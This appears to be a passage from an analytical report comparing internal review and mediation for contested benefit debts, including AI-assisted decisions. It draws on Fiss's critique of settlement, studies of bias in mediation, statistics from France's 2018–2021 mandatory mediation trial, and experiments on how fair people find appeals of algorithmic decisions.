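A cleaner who knows nothing about the averaging might put p at 0.3, which gives €2,010. A cleaner who has the monthly figures might put it at 0.9, which gives €930. The official's offer of €1,200 therefore looks attractive to an uninformed cleaner and poor to an informed one, although the correct debt is the same.

Fiss adds that someone who needs money immediately may knowingly accept too little. Suppose an authority has wrongly withheld €300 a month from a claimant for nine months. The claimant is certain to recover the €2,700 in another nine months, but has to borrow at 5% a month until then. To this claimant, the future payment is worth €2,700 ÷ 1.05⁹ ≈ €1,740 today. To someone whose savings earn 0.3% a month, it is worth about €2,628. An immediate offer of €1,800 would therefore tempt the claimant who has to borrow, but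 not one with savings.

Even if the statute forbids the authority to pay less than €300 a month, the two sides can reduce the total by agreeing on the facts. If they simply agree that the claimant was eligible for six of the nine months, the authority pays €1,800 instead of €2,700, at the lawful rate.

A poorer party may also lack the money to continue. Fiss argues that settling does not remove this disadvantage, because an opponent who can predict the other side's legal costs can reduce the offer by the same amount. This point applies less to administrative reviews, which often cost nothing and do not require a lawyer, but it matters again once court is the only remaining option.

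Fiss admits that unequal resources distort court judgments too, since the richer side usually presents its case better. But a judge can ask questions, call witnesses and invite outsiders to contribute. Fiss expects these measures to help only a little, though he sees a difference in principle between trying to counter inequality and accepting it. A reviewer-mediator who asks for the document behind February's €1,000 does some of what Fiss expects of a judge, but has no power to act on the answer.

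Court approval may not solve the problem. Fiss observes that a judge who has to approve a settlement must compare it with an imagined judgment, because there was no trial. Both parties now want the judge to believe that their bargain is lawful. Australia's Tribunal faces the same difficulty when it turns an agreement into its own decision. The lack of findings also causes trouble if the dispute returns. An agreement to halve this year's debt leaves open which months the income belonged to, so next year's match can repeat the averaging.

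An authority might try to avoid these problems by mediating only certain kinds of dispute, such as building permits but not benefit debts. Fiss doubts that anyone can sort cases this way, because the problems stem from factors such as the parties' wealth, not the subject of the case. The authority would do better to ask whether the person can afford to wait and has seen the calculation.

### Delgado on informality and prejudice

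Delgado, Dunn and colleagues (1985) argue in *Fairness and Formality* that informal procedures are likely to increase the risk of prejudice, especially against people with little power. This risk does not depend on money. They reason that people who hold prejudices act on them more in some situations than in others. Courts discourage prejudiced behaviour through norms of fairness, which are built into their rules and into what everyone expects of them. Informal procedures have fewer such restraints.

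An informal setting could be a phone call in which the official hears the affected person's accent and sees a fraud flag on the screen. A formal procedure that requires the official to support each finding with a document makes it harder to act on the accent or the flag. The flag may also be a source of prejudice if the model that produced it is biased.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that rules restrain bias. *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (LaFree and Rack, 1996) describes a 1972 study in which Thibaut, Walker and Lind gave male law students a test case and told them to consider only the lawful factors. Even students who acknowledged a personal bias gave less weight to the unlawful factors.

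LaFree and Rack then tested the argument on 312 court decisions and 154 mediated agreements in small claims in Albuquerque, New Mexico. In court, claimants obtained on average about 65% of the amount they claimed, compared with 61% in mediation. Much of the difference between ethnic groups and between men and women came from the kinds of cases they were involved in. After the researchers accounted for this, the gaps in court disappeared but some in mediation remained. Anglo (non-Hispanic white) claimants obtained more if at least one of the two mediators was Anglo, and minority women obtained less if both mediators were women.

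Minority women brought only 21 of the mediated claims that the researchers analysed, so the finding about them should be treated with caution. If pairs of women mediated a proportionate share of these claims, they handled six or seven, and one or two unusual cases could have a large effect on the result. The comparison also leaves out the roughly one third of mediations that ended without agreement. *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* explains that researchers can assign people to mediation at random, but not to reaching an agreement, so the people who settle may differ from those who go to trial.

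The Albuquerque mediators were volunteers trained not to give opinions on settlements or likely court outcomes. The results therefore apply more to facilitative mediators than to a reviewer-mediator, who is supposed to say when a calculation looks wrong. The disputes were also private and over at most $5,000, and no authority was defending its own decision. The wider evidence is thin too, and the title of an article by Bachar and Hensler ends with "We Still Don't Know" (discussed in Shack, 2018, *The Role of Prejudice and Bias in ADR*).

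The Resolution Systems Institute, an American organisation that studies court mediation, reports in its summary of the Albuquerque project that minority parties did worse in mediation but were the most satisfied. The gap disappeared when both mediators belonged to minorities. Garcia, Vise and Whitaker note in *Disputing Neutrality* that people who consider a mediator biased very rarely say so during the session. An authority that relies on complaints and satisfaction surveys would probably miss such a disadvantage, so it should compare the outcomes of similar cases across groups.

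A mediator can put more pressure on the weaker side without being prejudiced against it. An article in The Jury Expert (2009) proposes that mediators learn from experience that claimants concede more than defendants, so they expect claimants to concede and push them harder, which produces more concessions. A mediator who has watched hundreds of people give way to a benefit office could develop the same habit without noticing.

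### How much better a formal review is

Fiss compares settlement with the judgment of a public official who is independent of both parties. An internal reviewer works for one of them. The nominal reviewer who confirmed the cleaner's €2,400 asked no questions and could not open the payslips, so the formal procedure did nothing to reduce the imbalance. Fiss's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer an independent tribunal to a hasty bargain, but a much weaker reason to prefer an internal review to talks led by an outsider.

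The argument about prejudice has a similar limit, because a formal procedure restrains a reviewer only if its rules govern how the reviewer reasons. A reviewer who sees the fraud flag first and can answer the objection with a standard paragraph has plenty of room for bias, possibly more than a reviewer-mediator who has to record the evidence for each fact.

Informal talk can also suit people without lawyers. The cleaner can say that there was little work in February without knowing that averaging is a ground for objection. But the cleaner has this conversation only once, with an official who has it every day. LaFree and Rack use the legal scholar Marc Galanter's distinction between "repeat players", who gain expertise from many similar cases, and "one-shot" players. They suggest that one-shot players may be particularly vulnerable in informal settings. An authority could even learn from its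 records which offers people in urgent need tend to accept.

A legislature can limit the damage by setting minimum terms for a valid agreement. The simplest rule is that a person must not receive less than their legal entitlement or repay more than they really owe. This rule is weak in cases like that of the claimant who settled for six months' arrears, where the monthly rate was lawful and only the facts were wrong. It would work better if the authority also had to attach evidence for every fact that reduces a payment or raises a debt. The six-month agreement would then be invalid unless the authority showed why the other three months did not count. The cleaner's €1,200 agreement would also be invalid, because nobody could produce evidence of the €3,600 income it implies.

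Such a rule would make some honest compromises harder. The law could therefore allow an estimate when the payslips no longer exist, as long as the agreement states what is missing and how the parties reached the figure.

*Three Things To Be Against (2010)*, a later response to Fiss, treats both opposition to settlement and unquestioning enthusiasm for it as too simple. For AI-assisted decisions, a lot depends on whether someone establishes the facts before bargaining starts. A formal review usually assigns someone to do this, but mediation can easily go ahead without anyone responsible for it.

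### When the mediator may also decide

A reviewer-mediator who can decide the case if the talks fail prevents a deadlock, but the cleaner may hide the second employer from someone who could later rule on the case. A casual remark that €1,200 "seems reasonable" also sounds like the ruling, so the cleaner may agree because refusing looks pointless. A reviewer-mediator who cannot decide the case is less intimidating but easier for the authority to ignore.

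Separate talks with each side make the double role harder. Suppose the official tells the reviewer-mediator in private that the cleaner's second employer has a history of paying cash. If the reviewer-mediator later decides the case, this remark may influence the result even though the cleaner never had a chance to answer it. *Hybrid Dispute Resolution Processes* discusses such due process concerns and the need for informed consent, both to one person holding the two roles and to how that person treats confidential information.

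McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, tested the effect of a mediator's power to decide in a field experiment at a community mediation centre. They randomly assigned disputants and third parties to one of three procedures, which differed in what happened if the disputants failed to agree:

| Procedure | If the talks failed | Behaviour during the talks |
|---|---|---|
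| Mediation alone | The hearing ended | Less problem solving, more hostility and competition |
| Mediation, then a decision by the same person | The mediator decided | More problem solving, less hostility and competition |
| Mediation, then a decision by a different person | Someone absent from the talks decided | Intermediate |

The third parties were less involved throughout the session when someone else would decide afterwards. They may have felt less responsible for the result because another person would deal with a failure.

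Because disputants were randomly assigned, the differences are unlikely to come from friendlier people choosing one procedure over another. The experiment is good evidence that a mediator's power to decide does not have to harm the talks. But disputants may be polite because they are looking for a solution or because they want to impress the person who will rule on their case. Problem solving also does not guarantee a correct outcome, even when both sides are civil, as the cleaner and the official who halved the debt were.

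Community disputes, such as two neighbours arguing about noise, also differ from disputes between a citizen and an authority. Both neighbours know what happens on their street, and both risk losing if a third person decides. In a benefit dispute, the authority holds the records and has already made the decision. If talks fail, that decision remains in force, so failure hurts mainly the affected person. Neighbours can also agree on almost any solution, whereas a statute may allow only one correct benefit amount.

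Because of these differences, it matters who employs the reviewer-mediator. An independent reviewer-mediator with the power to decide puts pressure on the authority as well, because the ruling might go against it. If the reviewer-mediator works for the authority, the affected person has more reason to fear the ruling than the official does. The experiment's finding therefore applies better to an independent tribunal than to an authority's own complaints office.

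The threat of a ruling may not make everyone more flexible either. In the laboratory study *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, Johnson and Tullar (1972) varied the intervention bargainers expected and their need to save face. Those with a high need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no third party to intervene. An official who has to defend the computer's figure in front of colleagues may have this need, though laboratory bargaining differs greatly from an administrative hearing.

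One compromise would give the reviewer-mediator power over the procedure but not the amount. They could order the authority to disclose its calculation and pause collection, while someone else would decide the debt if the talks failed. The authority could no longer ignore the mediator completely, and the cleaner would have less to fear from being honest. None of these experiments tested this arrangement.

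### Protections against a bad agreement

The cleaner signed out of ignorance and fear, and the claimant signed because they could not put off paying the rent. We can use their agreements to test specific protections. The ratings below are judgements about these two invented cases, not experimental results.

| Protection | Cleaner's debt | Claimant's arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the inputs before talks | Strong | Weak |
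| Independent advice | Strong | Moderate |
| Confidentiality | Moderate | Weak |
| Cooling-off period | Weak | Weak |
| No waiver of appeal | Moderate | Strong |
| Separate decider | Moderate | Weak |

Disclosure helps the cleaner most if the authority sends the monthly figures, and the source of each, before anyone makes an offer. Otherwise, later offers may stay close to the first sum proposed. If the decision involved a learned risk score, the person needs the facts the official relied on and the model's error rate, not a list of every input. The claimant, however, already knows that nine months are missing and is giving up three of them to get a faster outcome.

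An independent adviser could spot the averaging and warn the claimant that the authority has no basis for leaving out three months. Fiss doubts that publicly funded legal services can make the parties equal, partly because governments provide so few of them. A short check before signing would be cheaper than full representation and would catch the problems in both agreements. The reviewer-mediator cannot replace the adviser, since someone who has to stay neutral, or who works for the authority, cannot act for the claimant.

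Confidentiality must still allow the authority to calculate the correct debt. If the authority cannot use what the cleaner says about the second employer, it will count only the €1,200 of declared income and wrongly reduce the debt to zero. A better rule would let the authority use this information to recalculate the debt, but not to impose a penalty or open a fraud investigation. Confidentiality should also not prevent people from complaining about the mediator later, since they seldom object during the session.

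A cooling-off period helps the cleaner mainly by allowing time to see an adviser. Unless the authority starts paying at once, the delay may even harm the claimant, because another week without money makes a poor offer more tempting.

If the claimant cannot sign away the right to appeal, the authority can pay the undisputed €1,800 and leave the other €900 to a reviewer or court. The claimant then no longer has to give up three months' benefit to pay the rent. The authority may object that it has little reason to settle a case that can be reopened. A reasonable appeal deadline would serve its legitimate interest in closing files, but a public authority has no legitimate interest in keeping money it owes.

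A separate decider makes it safer for the cleaner to talk about the second job, and prevents the reviewer-mediator from using the threat of a ruling to get a signature. However, a second person has to read the file, and the mediator may be less committed, as McGillicuddy and colleagues observed. To save some of the work, the reviewer-mediator could pass on the documents and the agreed facts, but not the offers or anything either side said in private. The decider should still be free to question an agreed fact, because both sides may have accepted €1,000 for February without looking at a payslip.

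## The French trial of review followed by mediation

In a trial between 2018 and 2021, France assigned review and mediation to different people. In most of the social disputes covered, the authority first had to review its own decision. Anyone who still disagreed had to request mediation before going to court, and the mediator could not decide the case. The trial produced more than 4,000 completed mediations, mostly about benefits or jobseeker status, but its results do not separate AI-assisted decisions from others.

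### How the two steps worked

French law calls the first step a mandatory prior review (RAPO) and the second a mandatory prior mediation (MPO). The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, supervised the trial. Its final report, *Expérimentation de la médiation préalable obligatoire (MPO)* (2021), traces the mediation step to a 2015 working group. The group found that people did not see the mandatory review as an objective second look because the reviewers belonged to the authority, so the review did not stop them from going to court. Mediation was meant to bring in a neutral third person after the review had failed.

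In three regions, Pôle emploi, the national employment agency (now France Travail), had its own regional mediators handle disputes about removal from the jobseekers' register and about a state allowance for the long-term unemployed. In six départements, volunteers for the Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights), the national ombudsman, mediated disputes about the minimum income, housing benefit and a year-end bonus. Disputes about the bonus required no prior review, and disputes about the state allowance required one only if the agency was demanding money back. Other mediators handled disputes between public employees and their employers.

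Suppose the cleaner's €2,400 debt had concerned the minimum income. The cleaner would first have asked the president of the departmental council for a review. If the council confirmed the debt, the cleaner would have had to contact the Defender within the time limit for going to court. That request stopped the time limit from running, and it restarted from zero once either side or the mediator clearly declared the mediation over. In ordinary French mediation, the time limit stopped running only when both sides agreed to mediate.

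The mediation was mandatory only in that people had to request it before going to court. The cleaner could have ended it at once and gone to court. If someone skipped the request, the court rejected the claim and sent the file to the mediator. This happened 290 times in three years.

### Internal and external mediators

Over those three years, the mediators received 5,516 requests, began 4,810 mediations and completed 4,364. Of these, 3,312 (76%) ended in agreement. The overall rate conceals large differences between the organisations that provided the mediators:

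| Mediators | Position | Status | Agreement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment agency | Internal | Professional | 98% | 30 days |
| Education ministry | Internal | Volunteer | 68% | 52 days |
| Local government staffing centres | External | Professional | 52% | 70 days |
| Defender of Rights | External | Volunteer | 37% | 109 days |

The Conseil d'État concludes that internal and professional mediators were more effective. External mediators took longer to get information from the offices they dealt with, some of which were wary of them. The Defender's volunteers often asked the benefit offices' own mediators for help, which added a step. The agency's mediators, by contrast, worked full time, came from its senior staff and had 120 hours of specialised training.

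These are plausible reasons for the difference in speed, but the table has only one organisation for each combination of position and status. The organisations also handled different disputes. A jobseeker who missed an appointment may need a different kind of help from someone with a minimum-income debt. Results also varied widely within organisations. In the last year, the Defender's volunteers reached agreement in 16% of cases in Haute-Garonne and 49% in Loire-Atlantique, although they had the same status and employer.

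Some claimants saw internal mediators as allies of the authority, while some officials saw them as advocates for the claimant. The Conseil d'État treats the advantage of external mediators as mainly one of perception, which better communication could offset. This seems to understate that advantage, because someone who knows an authority's rules and habits well is good at explaining its decisions but may also share the assumptions behind them.

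The report's figures are not entirely consistent. Its text gives a failure rate of 26%, but the 978 failures it reports are only 22% of the 4,364 completed mediations. Agreements and failures also add up to 74 fewer than that total.

### Agreements in which nothing changed

A mediation counted as successful if the authority changed its decision or the way the decision was applied, or if the mediation ended in an agreement without concession, which the Conseil d'État calls a "pedagogical" mediation. Pedagogical mediations made up nearly 70% of the employment agency's agreements in 2020–21.

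Working out the results per 100 completed mediations makes the two main organisations look much more alike. For the agency, the calculation uses the exact share of 69%. The Defender's share was only 6% in 2020–21 but 53% the year before, so it gives a range:

employment agency: 98 × (1 − 0.69) ≈ 30 changed decisions

Defender, with the 2020–21 share: 37 × (1 − 0.06) ≈ 35

Defender, with the 2019–20 share: 37 × (1 − 0.53) ≈ 17

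| Per 100 completed mediations | Employment agency | Defender of Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, with a change | 30 | 17 to 35 |
| Agreement, without any change | 68 | 2 to 20 |
| No agreement | 2 | 63 |

These figures are rough because the agreement rates cover all three years, whereas each share without concession covers a single year. For the Defender's first two years, the report's text also gives shares without concession of 45% and 63%, but its table gives 34% and 53%. Using 63% would lower the bottom of the range to about 14. The text also attributes 3,047 agreements in social disputes to 2020–21 alone, although that number matches the total for the whole trial.

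The annual statistics allow a cleaner calculation for the Defender's last year. The volunteers completed 404 mediations, and the authority made some change in 119 of them. That is 29 per 100, almost the same as the agency's 30, although the agreement rates were very different. The agency's mediators were much more successful at getting people to accept an unchanged decision, but there is little sign that they got decisions changed more often.

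The figure of 30 changes per 100 does not show how many wrong decisions were corrected, because it also includes changes in how the agency applied a decision. If the agency had let the cleaner repay the full €2,400 in instalments, that would have counted as such a change.

The 68 unchanged decisions are even harder to interpret. Many may have been correct, particularly where a review had already removed some errors, and a person benefits from understanding a correct decision. Others may have been wrong but well explained. The Conseil d'État also warns that some of these agreements may reflect resignation rather than acceptance, which it cannot rule out because the mediators did not always put the agreements in writing. An independent reviewer could have re-examined a random sample of these decisions, but the Conseil d'État reports no such check.

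The agreements rarely waived the right to go to court, because the trial's organisers feared that mediation would look like an attempt to discourage vulnerable people from suing. People who gave up could therefore usually change their minds. This removes one of the dangers of an unequal settlement, but only for people who still have the energy to continue.

The Conseil d'État also observes that being able to reach an agreement without conceding anything encourages the administration to rely on mediation. Some participants in the trial objected that a mediator should not have to explain what the authority could have explained in its decision letter. They have a point, since a notice with the monthly figures might have spared the cleaner the mediation.

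### Fewer court cases

Courts in the six départements registered 577 minimum-income cases in the year before the trial and 233 in its last year, a fall of 60%. Elsewhere in France, the number fell from 5,586 to 4,412, or 21%. If the trial areas had followed the rest of the country, they would have had:

expected cases = 577 × (4,412 ÷ 5,586) ≈ 456

The actual number was about 223 lower. Housing benefit cases also fell by 29% in the trial areas but rose by 31% elsewhere. The gap was smaller for employment agency cases, which fell by 31% in the trial areas and 21% elsewhere.

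The pattern is encouraging, but the government chose the areas rather than assigning them at random, so they may have differed from the rest of the country in other ways, such as how many debts their councils raised. The fall in minimum-income cases ranged from 32% in Haute-Garonne to 78% in Maine-et-Loire, so local circumstances mattered. The pandemic disrupted the last year, and the counts include claims that the courts later rejected as inadmissible.

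The Conseil d'État says that mediation did not clearly and significantly reduce the courts' caseload, and that the positive effect it sees in some areas cannot be properly quantified. Even a precise estimate would not show why people stayed out of court, since some had their debts cancelled but others may have given up.

### What claimants reported

For the Défenseur des droits' *Recours à la médiation préalable obligatoire* (2021), pollsters contacted all 1,453 people who had requested mandatory mediation from the institution between May 2018 and October 2020. The analysis uses 411 nearly complete questionnaires, weighted to resemble the whole group. Most respondents were short of money, and 77% had disputed a demand for repayment.

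Half of the respondents had requested mediation because they wanted to contest the decision without going to court. Another 37% would have preferred to go straight to court. Only 66% remembered any exchange with one of the Defender's volunteers, a low share given that mediation consists of such exchanges. Some had dropped out or made an inadmissible request, and the volunteers resolved some files without a formal conversation.

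Of the 295 people who had contact with a volunteer, 32% obtained a change, 57% received a refusal and 6% never got an answer from the authority. The 32% is close to the 29 changes per 100 in the Defender's last year. Among those who obtained a change, 40% had their debt reduced, 39% had it cancelled and 16% could pay in instalments.

People valued talking to a volunteer even when they were refused. Of those in contact with a volunteer, 71% said the volunteer had listened to them more than the authority had, as did 60% of those who were refused. Almost two thirds of the people refused still thought the volunteer had helped their case. But only 32% of those refused said they understood why they had been refused. The share was 46% when the volunteer had explained the refusal and 8% when nobody had.

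These answers make it harder to assume that people were convinced when a decision was left unchanged. However, most refusals in the Defender's cases counted as failures, not as agreements without concession. The survey did not include the employment agency's claimants, so it cannot show how many of them accepted the agency's explanation and how many gave up because they were tired of arguing.

Overall, 27% of respondents went on to court. The share was 10% among people who had obtained a change and 43% among those who had been refused. The most worrying answers came from 221 people who had not obtained a satisfactory solution but did not go to court. Of these, 41% did not know that they could go to court, even though the procedure was meant to come before a court case. Others were discouraged (21%), expected the case to take too long (19%) or feared the cost (16%).

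When asked whether mediation had been an obstacle to reaching a judge, 20% of those without a satisfactory solution said yes and 64% said no. Among people who had wanted to go to court from the start, 30% called it an obstacle, and half of this group never went. Some might have given up anyway. The mediation also reached people who would never have gone to court, which the Defender considers its main achievement.

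The survey has no comparison group of people who could go straight from review to court, so it cannot show which effect was larger. The Defender was also evaluating its own service, and people who had abandoned their case may have been less willing to talk about it. However, the survey produced many unflattering answers, so it does not look promotional.

### Obstacles before court

The Conseil d'État acknowledges that the two steps could feel like an "obstacle course" to people who wanted a judge to hear their case. They had to make much the same complaint twice, and taxpayers paid for two services with similar aims. The limited list of eligible disputes also caused confusion. The mediators rejected 706 requests as inadmissible, 13% of the total, although the employment agency rejected hardly any.

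In the minimum-income disputes, the review also restricted what mediation could achieve. The national family benefits fund required any solution found in mediation to go back to the committee that had reviewed the case. The mediator could present the case to the committee again only with new evidence. Some departmental councils relaxed this requirement and had a real discussion with the claimant. Others, according to the Defender, were tempted to treat mediation as a repeat of the review.

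The requirement for new evidence sounds reasonable, since the committee should not have to answer the same letter twice. Payslips the cleaner had not sent before would qualify and could correct the debt. But if the committee had received the payslips and ignored them, the cleaner would have nothing new to offer, despite having a greater need to reopen the review.

Most benefit offices and departmental councils refused on principle to suspend debt recovery during mediation, so they had no reason to hurry. With deductions of €100 a month, a mediation of 109 days would cost the cleaner at least €300, half of the correct debt. The Defender warned that people might see little point in going to court once the authority had recovered the full debt. Starting a court case did not suspend recovery either, but requiring mediation first gave the authority more time to collect before a judge saw the case.

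In the survey, 57% of respondents said the length of the procedure had hurt their finances, and 62% said it had hurt their morale. Among those whose procedure had lasted more than three months, both figures were 67%.

### Replacing, reordering or choosing a step

The Conseil d'État proposed shortening the process at the employment agency by dropping the review and keeping the mediation. The agency's national mediator was confident of handling the extra cases. Elsewhere, the Conseil feared that mediators would be overwhelmed, because the review committees handled far more disputes than existing mediators could take on. A committee with representatives of several interests may also object if a mediator and one manager can undo its work.

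For the minimum income and housing benefit, the Conseil d'État instead recommended abandoning mandatory mediation and encouraging voluntary mediation alongside the review. The benefit offices wanted this, but the Defender and the departmental councils were divided about the scheme's value. The report suggests that an agreement rate of 31% might be too low to justify the effort. But about as many decisions changed per 100 completed mediations as at the employment agency, where the report called the trial a great success. Its recommendations make more sense as a judgement about speed, cost and the authority's willingness to take part than about how many decisions changed.

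Reversing the order would let people talk to a mediator before the committee had taken a position. The official would have less to defend, and the cleaner could learn that the payslips mattered while there was still time to send them to the committee. The drawback is again that mediators would have more cases. A review on the papers can correct obvious mistakes without a conversation, so doing it first leaves mediators more time for the rest.

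This filtering also makes mediation hard to judge, for the same reason that the success rates of British reconsiderations and tribunals are hard to compare. The mediators handled disputes that a review had failed to resolve, so their results do not show what they would achieve with new objections.

The last possibility is to use either review or mediation, with the choice set by law for each type of dispute or left to each person. A free choice would suit both people who want to talk and people who want a ruling. It would be less useful to someone like the cleaner, who does not yet know whether the problem is a missing fact, a wrong rule or a misunderstanding. If choosing one step ruled out the other, the cleaner could lose a full review by picking mediation because it sounded friendlier.

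### Applying the results to AI-assisted decisions

Some of the disputed debts may have begun with an automatic calculation or a data match, but neither the trial statistics nor the survey records which ones. The results therefore cannot show whether mediators noticed software errors, or whether people accept an explanation more readily when a computer made the decision.

The gap between agreements and changed decisions carries over to AI-assisted decisions because it comes from how the trial measured success. An authority could report 98% agreement about debts calculated by faulty software while changing fewer than a third of them. It would need to publish at least three separate numbers: how many decisions it corrected, how many times it changed only the payment terms, and how many people accepted an explanation without any change.

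The demand for new evidence could be even more harmful if software applies the wrong legal rule. The person's income, address and family may all be recorded correctly, so they have no new fact to submit, only a new argument that the program applied the law incorrectly. A scheme for AI-assisted decisions should therefore accept a newly identified fault in the rule or the data match as a reason to reopen the review.

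Internal mediators would probably have the same advantage as internal reviewers in obtaining the system's inputs, but access helps little if the authority itself does not understand a risk score.

### The permanent scheme

Parliament made mandatory mediation permanent in December 2021, and a decree of March 2022 set out which decisions it covers. In his *Rapport 2024* (2025), the national mediator of France Travail, the employment agency, complains that the decree lists decisions one by one. He had wanted it to cover every dispute with the agency that belongs in the administrative courts. The list omits refusals to register a jobseeker, for example, and cannot include schemes that do not yet exist. Claimants still have to work out whether their decision is on the list, because the courts reject a claim if the person skipped a required mediation.

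The agency's mediators are much busier than they were during the trial. They received 45,316 requests for all kinds of mediation in 2022 and 52,464 in 2023, an increase that the Médiateur national France Travail attributed mainly to the growth of mandatory mediation. Requests rose again to 58,418 in 2024, which he attributed to the constant changes to the rules on unemployment benefit.

The agency's classification of results still leaves the trial's main question unanswered. A "total" mediation satisfies the request completely, but a mediation also counts as successful if it only restores dialogue and calms the conflict. This second group could include people whose benefits were wrongly calculated.

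The mediators can, however, propose something that a reviewer bound by the rules might not. In 2024 they made 1,182 recommendations based on fairness, about 2% of all requests. One concerned a 52-year-old factory worker whose employer had dismissed her after a long illness because she was no longer fit for her job. The agency calculated her benefit over a period that included weeks in which she was still employed but received no wages. This made her reference wage €41.38 a day instead of €67.62. The Médiateur national France Travail reports that the regional mediator recommended leaving those weeks out. As in the cleaner's case, the problem was the period used to calculate the average, but here the regulations required the agency to include those weeks.

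The Defender's current caseload looks quite different from the trial's. According to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), foreigners' rights made up 41% of the complaints it received in 2025, and most of those concerned problems renewing a residence permit. Getting a reply from an office that has not responded may be enough to settle such a case, whereas in the trial a review had usually just confirmed the decision. The trial's 37% agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to the Defender's mediation today.

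Going to court remains much slower than either step. In *Conseil et contrôle de l'État*, an opinion for the National Assembly, Warsmann (2025) puts the average time for ordinary cases at one year and five months. He wants to strengthen mandatory reviews and expand mediation to reduce the number of cases. Administrative tribunals registered more than 333,000 cases in 2025, nearly 20% more than the year before, according to the Conseil d'État's *Activité juridictionnelle et consultative des juridictions administratives en 2025* (2026). That total covers every kind of administrative dispute, so it is little help in judging whether the permanent scheme works.

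The Conseil d'État expects artificial intelligence to increase the workload by making it easier to file claims, often with unnecessary material. The same tools could help people like the cleaner write objections they would otherwise never have sent. Someone would still have to read those objections, and the employment agency's mediator had already warned of a possible staff shortage in 2025.

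## What affected people prefer and consider fair

In the French survey, most people who had contact with one of the Defender's volunteers felt listened to, even when the authority refused to change anything. Experiments on automated decisions help to explain such reactions, but they measure which procedure people would choose (preference) or how they rate a procedure, usually on a scale (perceived fairness). They do not measure protection, which depends on whether the debt is correct and what happens to the person in the meantime.

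### Control over the process and over the outcome

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker distinguished process control, which is control over the evidence and arguments used to settle a dispute, from decision control, which is the power to determine the result. They argued that people in a serious conflict will let an outsider decide as long as they can present their own case.

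Thibaut and Walker thought people value process control mainly because it helps them get a fair result. The psychologist Tom Tyler gives more weight to how people experience the process. In his account, people accept a decision if they feel that they had a chance to give their side, that the process was neutral, that they were treated with respect, and that they got an explanation they could understand. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* applies this account to automated decisions.

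The table applies the distinction to the procedures the cleaner might face.

| Procedure | Control over the process | Control over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic review without contact | None | None |
| Review of a written objection | Some | None |
| Fresh review with a call | Considerable | None |
| Mediation | Considerable | Can refuse an offer, but not the debt |

Mediation gives the cleaner less control over the outcome than it seems to, because refusing an offer leaves the €2,400 debt in force.

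If people mainly want process control, a reviewer who phones them should satisfy them about as well as a mediator. If they want outcome control, they should prefer mediation, though they may change their minds once they learn what happens if it fails. In both cases, automatic review should be the least popular option, even where it corrects the most debts.

### Whether a right to appeal makes a decision seem fairer

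In an early experiment, Vaccaro and co-authors (2020) tested several ways to appeal a social media platform's decision, and none improved perceptions compared with having no appeal.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, obtained a different result with 267 online participants. Everyone read about Kim, a fictional bank customer who had been refused a loan. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a human checked cases in which the software was uncertain, whether Kim could contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Participants then rated the procedure from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree) on seven aspects, including voice, influence over the outcome, consistency and the possibility of correction.

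The researchers reported effects as partial eta squared:

partial η² = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

The right to contest had a large effect on perceived procedural fairness by the usual conventions in psychology (partial η² = 0.14). Explanations had an even larger effect on whether people thought the bank had informed Kim fairly (0.22). Human oversight of the first decision had no detectable effect on perceived procedural fairness, and a further statistical test gave moderate evidence of no effect.

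The 0.14 is less impressive on closer inspection. The right to contest had by far its largest effect on the rating for correctability (0.46), and that question is largely about whether an appeal exists. The ratings for voice and influence, which are closer to Thibaut and Walker's two kinds of control, stayed negative:

| What Kim could do after the refusal | Voice | Influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
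| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information, with the same system deciding again | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a different human for a new decision on the same information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

An appeal raised the voice rating by more than one point and the influence rating by less than half a point. Participants still tended to disagree that Kim had much voice or influence, perhaps partly because neither appeal included a conversation. When the researchers asked what would make the process fairer, 47 of the 267 participants wanted Kim to be able to discuss the case with a human, and some suggested negotiation. But another 47 pointed out that leaving humans out makes the process faster.

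The two appeals did not differ significantly in overall procedural fairness, although they would protect the cleaner in different ways. In the first, the cleaner could send the payslips, but the software might divide the yearly income by twelve again. In the second, a human could notice that the income had been averaged but would not have the payslips. Either appeal could leave the debt at €2,400. Correcting it requires both the payslips and a human decision-maker, a combination the experiment did not test.

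The loan experiment is stronger evidence that people want some way to contest a decision than that they prefer a particular way. It also doesn't settle the disagreement with Vaccaro and co-authors, because losing a bank loan is very different from losing a social media post.

### Which review people choose

Lyons and co-authors compared several kinds of review in a 2022 study. According to Yurrita and colleagues, participants thought the fairest review was one that accepted new information, and said it gave them a voice. They cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out.

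The loan experiment found no such advantage for new information, possibly because the two studies presented the options differently. Participants in the 2022 study could compare several reviews, whereas those in the loan experiment saw only one. An earlier study by Nagtegaal suggests that being able to compare options matters. For complex tasks, public employees considered a human working with an algorithm fairer than a human alone only if they saw both options side by side.

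An authority studying people's preferences should show them both review and mediation if it plans to let them choose. If the law assigns everyone to the same procedure, people will judge it without seeing the alternative, as in the loan experiment, so the study should show each person only one. A procedure that people strongly prefer in a side-by-side comparison may therefore satisfy them little more than the alternative would once it is in use.

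In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023), Lyons, Miller and Velloso examined why people generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. They theorised that people expect a human to be easier to influence, which would improve their chance of a favourable result. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure they were understood.

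This supports Thibaut and Walker's view that people want process control partly to influence the outcome. It also shows why the procedures people prefer may not protect them. The cleaner needs a reviewer who can be persuaded by payslips, but someone who does owe the full €2,400 might also like a reviewer who is easy to persuade. A reviewer who responds to charm or persistence would disadvantage people who find it hard to speak up.

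Another study by Lyons and co-authors (2025) varied the reviewer, their independence, the form of communication, the style of the review and its cost. People favoured human reviewers who decide afresh and talk to them directly. A fresh review with a call fits this preference, and it also found the most errors in the invented comparison of detection rates. Wanting to talk to the decision-maker is different from wanting to bargain with the authority, so this preference does not count as support for mediation.

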